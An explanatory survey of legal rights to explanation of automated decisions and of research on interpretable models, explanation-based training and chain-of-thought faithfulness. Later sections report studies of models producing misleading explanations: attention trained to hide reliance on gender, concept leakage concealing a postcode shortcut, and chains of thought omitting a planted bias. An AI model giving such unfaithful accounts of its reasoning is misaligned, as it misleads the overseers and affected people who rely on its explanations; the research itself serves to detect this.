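The European Union's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. One of its recitals, which are non-binding paragraphs that introduce an EU law, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the binding articles contained that right.

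The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not let her understand her score. The agency provided nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that the agency had done enough.

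The court that heard CK's next challenge doubted that the agency's account was true. The score the agency had disclosed to her suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court proposed that the agency give CK her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

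The CJEU agreed that CK had a right to an explanation. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula or algorithm nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the agency might meet the requirement by telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual test run by the company itself. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the applicant may see. The regulator or court can therefore check the explanation, though the applicant may not be able to.

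The rules on automated decisions could cover the agency even though it had produced a score and left the refusal to the phone company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, producing a score can itself count as the automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to deal with the customer.

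Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts fraud detection.

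It is unclear when this right takes effect. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the delayed part, so a refused applicant would probably struggle to use the right before December 2027.

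Most of these texts govern the explanation a company gives. The main exception is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

| Text | What it requires | What it governs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, notice duty | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | The account, which must match the factors used | In force |
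| CFPB Circular 2022-03 | No model whose reasons the lender cannot identify | The choice of model | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The account | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The account | Formally applicable, but dependent on delayed definitions |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A design that lets users interpret the output | The system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
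| Colorado's AI law | Disclosure of AI use and data, and correction of errors | The account and the data | From 1 January 2027 |

Even Article 13 does not require a model that people can read. A developer could try to satisfy it with a complex model and good documentation.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the law should go further. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

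She also disputed that readable models are less accurate. She reported that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of late payments. Her theoretical argument is that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy. A large set of such models probably includes a simple one, though finding it can be computationally hard.

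One of her examples was a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

Her best-known case is a competition that FICO ran in 2018 with several universities and Google. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then explain it. Rudin's team decided they didn't need a black box. They grouped the 23 factors into ten small scores, each readable by itself, and combined those into an overall risk. The model was right about 74%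 of the time, roughly as often as the neural networks and other complex models they tried. A team from IBM won the main prize with another readable model, a short set of rules.

This is strong evidence about that dataset, but the dataset favoured explainable models. One of its 23 factors was a risk estimate that already combined other information from the applicant's credit file, so FICO had in effect done much of the difficult work before the competition began. A lender with raw transaction records might see a larger gap. Even a small gap can matter, since a difference of half a percentage point is within the noise on 10,000 applicants but could be worth a lot to a bank with millions of applicants.

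A medical case with less preprocessing of that kind supports Rudin. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that added up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few interactions between pairs. It scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, while a random forest, a standard complex method, scored 0.846. Its curves also showed that it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the pattern was real but would have been dangerous to act on. A doctor could see the asthma term and remove it. A more opaque model trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

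Showing people exactly how a model works does not always help them use it well or catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them how it worked. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more sensibly. They were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

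Rudin proposed barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A milder version would make companies publish the accuracy of the best readable model they could find. Either rule would govern the model itself, and the second would also produce evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one. Both assume that someone can build a readable model that competes with the black box. That is quite plausible for credit files, but nobody has a points table that can recognise birds or write software.

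### Concept bottlenecks

For images, one compromise is to make only part of the network readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues split the task in two. A neural network first uses the image to estimate concepts chosen by people, and a second model makes the prediction using only those estimates. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the prediction is a grade of arthritis severity.

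The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had an average error of about 0.42 on the grading scale, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 species of birds, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified about 20% of the images, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The design also allowed the researchers to imitate a doctor checking the concepts, and when they replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with the right values, the error fell to about 0.3.

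Later work showed that a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the named concepts are the model's reasons. The first network usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and training can put information unrelated to the concept in the decimals. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model concepts that should have been useless for telling whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it still did much better than chance.

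A bank could run into the same problem. Suppose its model first estimates "stable employment" and a few other concepts, then decides from those estimates. If the employment estimate is 0.83 for one postcode and 0.81 for another, the second stage can respond to the postcode, while the bank truthfully writes in its letter that employment decided the case. Training both stages together makes this leakage more likely, because it rewards the first stage for passing on any information that helps the second. Rounding every concept to yes or no removes most of the leakage. It also tends to lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, which suggests that some of the original accuracy came from the leak.

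In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs applied a related design to language models with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The model passes its internal representations through tens of thousands of concepts that people named in advance and a larger number that it learned in training. The company said it was about 90% as capable as comparable models. Nobody can list everything a language model needs to know, so the design also keeps a residual channel for whatever the concepts leave out. This makes it important to measure how much of each answer passes through that channel.

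### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI has tried restricting the connections inside a model, which does not require anyone to choose the concepts it uses. Leo Gao and colleagues argued in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that networks are hard to interpret partly because their units are so densely connected. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each internal unit was connected to only a few others.

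The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each one. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it, single or double. The part of the network that did this was small enough to follow by hand. One unit in the first layer responded to any quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double. In a later layer, an attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

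They tested this account by disabling parts of the model. It could still do the task when they disabled everything outside the identified part, but failed when they removed the few connections inside it. Across the tasks, the parts they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. This is good evidence of replacement, since the sparse models did the same tasks with simpler mechanisms. But the evidence is limited to tasks with short answers, and the explanations of more complicated behaviour were only partial.

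Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense arithmetic. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that the experimental model was at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Larger models had a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers did not know how to keep the mechanisms simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

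Requiring models to be sparse is so expensive that it is unlikely to become a general rule, unlike the proposals that frontier models keep their written reasoning legible. As an alternative, the researchers left the capable model dense and trained a sparse one alongside it, with translation layers that convert each model's activations into the other's. In early experiments, changing a readable feature in the sparse model produced roughly the expected change in the dense model's behaviour. In December 2025, Florent Draye and colleagues reduced the expense by starting from models that were already trained. They removed more than 99% of the attention links between words with almost no loss in predictive performance. This makes it much easier to trace where information travels, though the weights that process it remain dense.

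## Training neural networks on human explanations, 2016 to 2023

Sparse networks and concept bottlenecks are readable by design. Some researchers instead kept ordinary networks and added explanations to the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They could plant a misleading feature in the training data, remove or reverse it in the test data, and see whether learning to explain had changed what the network relied on. Later researchers have replaced several of these methods, but few experiments test more directly whether explanation requirements change how a network reasons.

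### Selecting the words that justify an answer

One way to tie an answer to its explanation is to compute the answer from the explanation alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did this with two networks that predicted ratings from beer reviews. The generator took the whole review as input and selected some of its words. The encoder then predicted the rating for one aspect of the beer using only those words. For a five-star appearance rating, for example, the generator should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

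Lei and colleagues never showed the generator a human explanation. They trained the two networks together to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words).

The first term is small only if the selected words are enough to predict the rating. The second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered words in favour of phrases. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two penalties. An average review of 145 words has 2<sup>145</sup> possible selections, so training had to estimate the average loss from a few sampled selections. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that such estimates can vary widely, which makes the networks hard to train.

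People had marked the topic of each sentence in about 1,000 of the reviews. When the generator selected 14% of the words to justify appearance ratings, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention model limited to a similar share of the words. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a 2022 survey, reports that the method performed about as well as a model that read the full text, and in most cases used no more than 30% of it.

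The encoder relied on the selected words, since it received no others. But the words might not mean to the encoder what they mean to a reader, because the generator had processed the whole review before selecting them. In principle, the generator could select a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one, and the encoder could learn the code. Mo Yu and colleagues pointed out this kind of failure in 2019. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* trains the selector and the classifier separately, which makes it harder for such a code to develop between them.

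### Penalising reliance on the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of an input that should not matter. They explained a prediction by its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each input value changes very slightly. Their loss was

L = −Σ<sub>n,k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ₁ Σ<sub>n,d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ₂ Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>².

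Here x<sub>nd</sub> is the d-th value in example n, y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the network gives to class k. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalizes the network for responding to values that a person has marked as irrelevant; A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 for those values and 0 for all others. The third is a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

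The researchers tested the method on tiny images of 25 coloured pixels. Either of two rules could sort the images equally well, because in one class the four corners were the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row were all different colours, while in the other class neither was true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training step included some marked examples.

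The researchers next added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, its level on unaltered digits.

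The method can also help when nobody knows which features are misleading. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the features it relied on most as irrelevant, trained another, and repeated the process. On the coloured images, the second network learned the top-row rule without human help. The third did no better than guessing, because the features behind both rules had by then been marked irrelevant. This fits Rudin's argument that a dataset usually allows many accurate models, and the procedure gives an expert several to choose from.

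Misleading features in medical images are often harder to mark than the grey squares were. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from two collections. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. A network could do well in training by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. The networks seemed to do this partly from the patients' shoulders, so the researchers marked the edges of the images as irrelevant.

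The scores here use the same ranking scale as Caruana's pneumonia model, where guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary network scored 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the collection and the disease were unrelated. Adding the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.57. Other methods using the same marks did slightly better than the ordinary network. GradMask, a different gradient penalty, scored 0.74, and scrambling the edges of the training images gave 0.77, though results varied between runs.

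A second test, on pneumonia, showed more clearly that a network's behaviour can improve without its explanations improving. This time the misleading feature was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the ordinary network scored 0.20, far worse than guessing. A method called ActDiff, which trains a network to have similar activations whether or not the background is scrambled, raised the score to 0.68. But compared with the ordinary network, its maps of the pixels that influenced predictions overlapped less with the areas doctors had marked. GradMask had the best overlap but scored only 0.49.

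Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the marked area and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere. A misleading feature may also lie inside the area that doctors consider relevant, where none of these penalties would discourage the network from using it. The datasets were small and the training and test data differed extremely, so the experiments don't rule out a closer link between good maps and good generalisation in other settings. But they cast serious doubt on treating a sensible-looking map as evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut.

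Later researchers kept the same aim but changed the penalty. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its method of training on given reasons beat both ordinary training and a gradient penalty on three datasets with misleading features. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces raw gradients with maps that trace an output back through an image network layer by layer, and describes these maps as more stable and faithful.

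### Writing an explanation beside the label

Marking parts of an input cannot express every reason. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, therefore collected explanations in ordinary English for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", and the human explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

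The underlying dataset had about 570,000 pairs of sentences. As *NILE* (2020) describes, paid workers first highlighted the words that justified the label and then used them to write an explanation. A model that learns both tasks typically minimises a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on the label) + (1 − α) × (loss on the words of the explanation).

The second loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the human explanation, given the input and the words before it. Neither loss compares the explanation with the computation that produced the label, so a model could do well on both by picking labels with a shortcut and imitating human explanations separately. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers usually read 50 to 100 explanations by hand just to check that they make sense, because people word explanations so differently that automatic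 scoring is unreliable.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, asked whether the label and the explanation at least depend on some of the same things inside the model. They used T5, a Google language model with 220 million weights, trained to write a label followed by an explanation. The researchers who first trained T5 this way had warned that it might just make up a reasonable explanation.

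Wiegreffe and colleagues first considered the stricter design, in which one model writes an explanation and another must answer from it alone, as in the beer reviews. This worked badly for common-sense questions. For example, one question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation was that this usually indicates a good time. A reader needs to have seen the question to understand that explanation. A model given human explanations and the possible answers, but not the question, got 84.8% right, compared with 90.4% when it also saw the question. It got only 53.5% when given explanations written by the first model.

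They then ran two tests on the version of T5 that produced both outputs. In the first, they added random noise to the numbers representing the input words. The label and the explanation both held up under moderate noise and broke down at about the same noise level. In the second, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label, hid those words and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also made the labels less accurate.

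Wiegreffe and colleagues call these results necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Either test could have shown that the label and explanation were produced completely separately. But noise that makes a sentence unreadable would disrupt even two unrelated processes, and "hamburger" would matter to both a shortcut and an honest explanation. As in the mortgage study, the model gave its answer before its reasons, so learning to write explanations could change the labels only through the weights that the two tasks shared.

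### Agents that learned to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested whether that indirect route can change what a network relies on. They trained agents, networks that choose actions, in a simulated room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object when the other three were purple. In every other respect, such as shape and texture, the objects came in matching pairs, so an agent had to compare all four to find the right one.

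Some agents also had to predict explanations, which a program generated during training. When an agent was next to an object, the explanation described the object, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. After the agent made a choice, the explanation gave the reason the choice was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Lampinen and colleagues added the loss from predicting these explanations to the usual reinforcement learning losses. The agents were not told how to use the explanations and began with no knowledge of language.

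In a two-dimensional version of the room, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those trained without them. The agents without explanations had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but had not learned shape or texture well. In a three-dimensional version, where an agent had to remember objects outside its view, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

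The control experiments rule out several simpler accounts of the benefit:

- Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms did not help, so the benefit did not come from predicting just any structured text.
- Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing led to much slower learning.
- Training agents to reconstruct the whole image, which gives them far more information than a sentence, was not enough without explanations.
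- Supplying explanations as inputs did not help either, and it interfered with learning to predict them, presumably because the agent could copy the text.
- When only position and colour could matter, agents learned equally fast with and without explanations.

A further experiment tested whether explanations affected which features agents relied on. During training, the correct object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the reward by using any of the three. Each group trained with explanations received ones that mentioned only one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents trained on explanations about colour followed colour in 95.5% of tests,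 those trained on shape followed shape in 87.5%, and those trained on texture followed texture in 86.2%. The rewards were the same for every group, so the explanations determined which feature the agents used.

Explanations also helped agents learn to run experiments. In this version, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. In each of the first three trials, it could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object and see whether it earned a reward. A fourth trial, without the wand, offered a much larger reward. In the harder episodes, agents trained with explanations succeeded on the final trial 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without them.

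This is the clearest case of replacement in this early work, but Lampinen and colleagues ran each condition only two to five times. The program that wrote the explanations also had access to which feature mattered, so the agents may have gained as much from the information in the explanations as from the task of explaining. Lampinen and colleagues note that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found no improvement from using explanations as training targets in language tasks. Lampinen's group also thinks that agents could learn most of its tasks without explanations, given enough data, and that forcing a system to follow simple explanations could do harm in fields too complex for such explanations.

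### Explanations and misleading cues in language models

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They finetuned it (trained it further on a particular task) using 1,000 examples with a planted cue. For instance, every offensive post in the training set might be long and every inoffensive one short. Other cues were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a group that another model had computed and that people would struggle to recognise. They trained one version of GPT-3 to give only the answer and another to write a human-style explanation before the answer.

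Ludan and colleagues tested both versions on ordinary examples, where the cue no longer indicated the answer. They measured how much accuracy each version lost compared with training without the cue. They also measured the correlation between the cue and the model's answers, which is 1 if the answers follow the cue perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The averages were as follows.

| Task | Points lost, answer only | Points lost, with explanation | Correlation, answer only | Correlation, with explanation |
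|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible of two sentences | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Checking a factual claim | 15.1 | 6.0 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 20.3 | 4.9 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| Detecting offensive posts | 11.2 | 4.7 | 0.363 | 0.161 |

Explanations reduced reliance on the cue in all four tasks, with the largest reductions where the answer-only model had relied on it heavily. The researchers did not have to know about the cue in advance, whereas the gradient penalty works only if someone marks the misleading feature or recognises a better model afterwards.

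Without a planted cue, training on explanations lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three of the four tasks. A version with 2.7 billion weights lost an average of 13.2 points, perhaps because it wrote poor explanations. In a further test on e-SNLI, explanations improved accuracy only when the correlation between the cue and the right answer in the training data was above about 0.8. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not contain cues that strong.

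Ludan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by swapping explanations between examples with the same label. Relevant explanations had raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points on two of the tasks, and swapped ones still raised it by 2.85, so about a quarter of the benefit did not require a relevant explanation. They suggest that the extra text may distract the model from the cue. But on factual claims, the model's answers still correlated with the cue that people would struggle to recognise, though negatively (−0.427).

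GPT-3 could write the explanations itself when given ten human examples and the right answers. Training on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 points on e-SNLI, not far below the gains of 10.0 and 13.1 points from human explanations.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion. Learning to write explanations tended to make models more robust when training examples were scarce, but could make them less robust when examples were plentiful, so "explainability can come at the cost of robustness". Ludan and colleagues used only 1,000 examples for each task, which may account for some of the difference. On this evidence, training on explanations can make a language model rely less on a shortcut, but does not always do so.

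### Training attention to look acceptable

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately trained for a good explanation without an honest one. Their study is part of the work that cast doubt on attention weights as explanations. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the loss:

R = −λ log(1 − share of attention on forbidden words).

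The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no attention, and it grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. One task was to decide from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. They then forbade words such as "she" and "Mr".

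A standard network of the time, which passed information along the sentence before applying attention, was 96.4% accurate with the gender words in the data and 93.3% accurate without them. It originally placed 50.3% of its attention on those words. The penalty reduced that to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the network must still have been using gender.

Training that manipulated the network's attention produced a false explanation of its predictions, which misled the three graduate students who evaluated it. The students looked at predictions with the most attended words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown the original attention, but none when shown the manipulated attention. They rated how well the highlighted words captured the network's reasons at 2.67 out of 4 for the manipulated attention, only slightly below the 3.00 they gave the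 original.

Pruthi and colleagues then investigated how the information reached the network's output. On a similar task, identifying a person's gender from a biography, they set the attention on the forbidden words to zero after training. The network still got more than 99% right because it had already copied the information into the representations of neighbouring words. A simpler network could not copy the information this way. Instead, it learned larger numbers to represent the forbidden words, so even a tiny share of attention had a large effect.

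In one task the penalty did stop a network from using the forbidden words. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalized attention to the review, although only the review showed whether the critic liked the film. The simplest network's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing. The accuracy of BERT, a more powerful language model, fell only from 90.8% to 90.6%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the weaker networks were too small to classify the reviews accurately while keeping their attention off the forbidden words. If so, larger networks are harder to control with a penalty on attention.

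### Why some losses changed reliance

Penalties on gradients and penalties on attention both discourage a network from relying on marked parts of the input, but they measure different things. A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in an input, whereas attention is only one of the routes by which information can reach the output. Gradients can also mislead. A loan model could treat two neighbourhoods differently while its gradient was close to zero at every real postcode, if its output changed only between those postcodes. In 2019 Juyeon Heo and colleagues trained image networks to produce maps of input importance that were misleading in a broadly similar way, with little loss of accuracy.

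The networks also differed in what else they could rely on. The coloured images had a second rule that worked just as well, and the grey squares gave no information that the digits did not. An agent could earn its reward by using shape as easily as colour. In these cases, the network could satisfy the explanation loss by changing what it relied on, without losing accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which giving up the forbidden words would lower accuracy, so the networks could score better by changing their attention instead. A bank would face the same difficulty if postcode predicted repayment better than anything else it could use.

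Giving a model an alternative to a shortcut does not always stop it from using the shortcut, as the X-rays showed, and a written explanation can conceal that use. In Ludan and colleagues' test with offensive posts, the correlation between post length and GPT-3's answers fell only from 0.770 to 0.670 when the model learned to explain. The people who wrote the training explanations had described what the posts implied about others and had no reason to mention length, so GPT-3 learned to give their reasons while its answers still largely tracked post length. Human explanations could not teach it to report that shortcut, because doing so would require training on accounts of the model's own decisions.

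## Whether written reasoning steps are the real reasoning, 2021 to 2026

A chain of thought is more plausibly a model's own reasoning than an explanation copied from people, because models often answer more accurately after writing one. But the written steps can help produce an answer and still omit a factor that determined it, so researchers have tested separately whether a model uses its steps and whether the steps mention such factors.

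### Why writing steps raises accuracy

In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. This raised accuracy on one task, evaluating polynomials, from 32% to 51%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems when the examples included written steps, and 18% when they gave only answers.

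Written reasoning steps helped a smaller model only when they came before the answer. When the model wrote the steps after its answer, it did no better than with no steps. Writing a row of dots in place of the steps did not help either.

The usual explanation is that a Transformer runs out of layers and must write a result down before it can build on it further. For example, calculating ((7 × 8 − 19) × 6 + 45) ÷ 3 takes five operations, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. Suppose a model has enough layers for two such operations per word, with each number counting as one word.

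| Pass | The model reads | It works out | It writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sum | 7 × 8 = 56, then 56 − 19 = 37 | 37 |
| 2 | The sum and 37 | 37 × 6 = 222, then 222 + 45 = 267 | 267 |
| 3 | The sum, 37 and 267 | 267 ÷ 3 = 89 | 89 |

If this model had to answer at once, it would get no further than 37 and would have to guess. In general, a model that can do d sequential operations per word can do up to d × T by writing T words. The text is still incomplete because it leaves out 56 and 222, which the model can work out within one pass without writing them down.

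Some long problems don't need written steps. A model could add eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven by adding four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Newer models can also do more steps without writing them down.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, have proved formal versions of the argument. Under standard assumptions, a Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve. If it can write enough steps first, it can solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. These proofs concern what a Transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but a trained model may use its text differently.

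*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some of the accuracy gained by writing out steps has little to do with what the steps mean. Models trained to write meaningless dots have solved problems they otherwise failed, presumably because the extra text gives them more room for parallel computation. Models trained on random or corrupted steps can do about as well as models trained on correct ones. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the written steps are the real reasoning.

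### Cutting and corrupting the steps

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. If someone changed 37 to 38 in the sum above, a model that relied on its text would answer 91, while one that had already reached 89 would probably still answer 89.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a model's answers depend on its written steps, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They let the model write its steps, cut the text off at various points, and made the model answer from what was left. Averaged over the cutting points, the answer changed about 44% of the time on algebra problems but only 2% of the time on easy school science questions. When they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, the answer changed 52% of the time on the algebra problems and 7% on the science questions. On most of the tasks, larger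 models depended less on the written steps, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them.

Neither result is easy to interpret. An unchanged answer may mean only that the model had a second way to reach it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that step but could also recall it. A changed answer may mean only that the edited text was unlike anything the model would write.

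*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured how much this second problem matters. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, read group conversations and decided whether an assistant should speak. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so disrupting the format had a large effect by itself. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, which suggests that the content had a modest influence.

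Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, shuffled the sentences of the reasoning, and accuracy barely changed. This counts against the idea that a model follows the argument from beginning to end. It is compatible with the scratchpad explanation, since a model can use the number 267 wherever it appears.

Models also differ in how much they use their written reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after writing a chain of thought, on questions that mostly tested common sense and analysis. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. When the reinforcement learning models did change an answer, they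 were more likely than the chat models to correct a mistake.

### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought would mention an influence they had planted. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after several solved examples, whose options they had reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models tended to choose that letter and wrote reasons for their choice.

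One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. The model normally explained that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box and answered yes, but with the biased examples it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and answered no. Biasing the prompt in this and other ways lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

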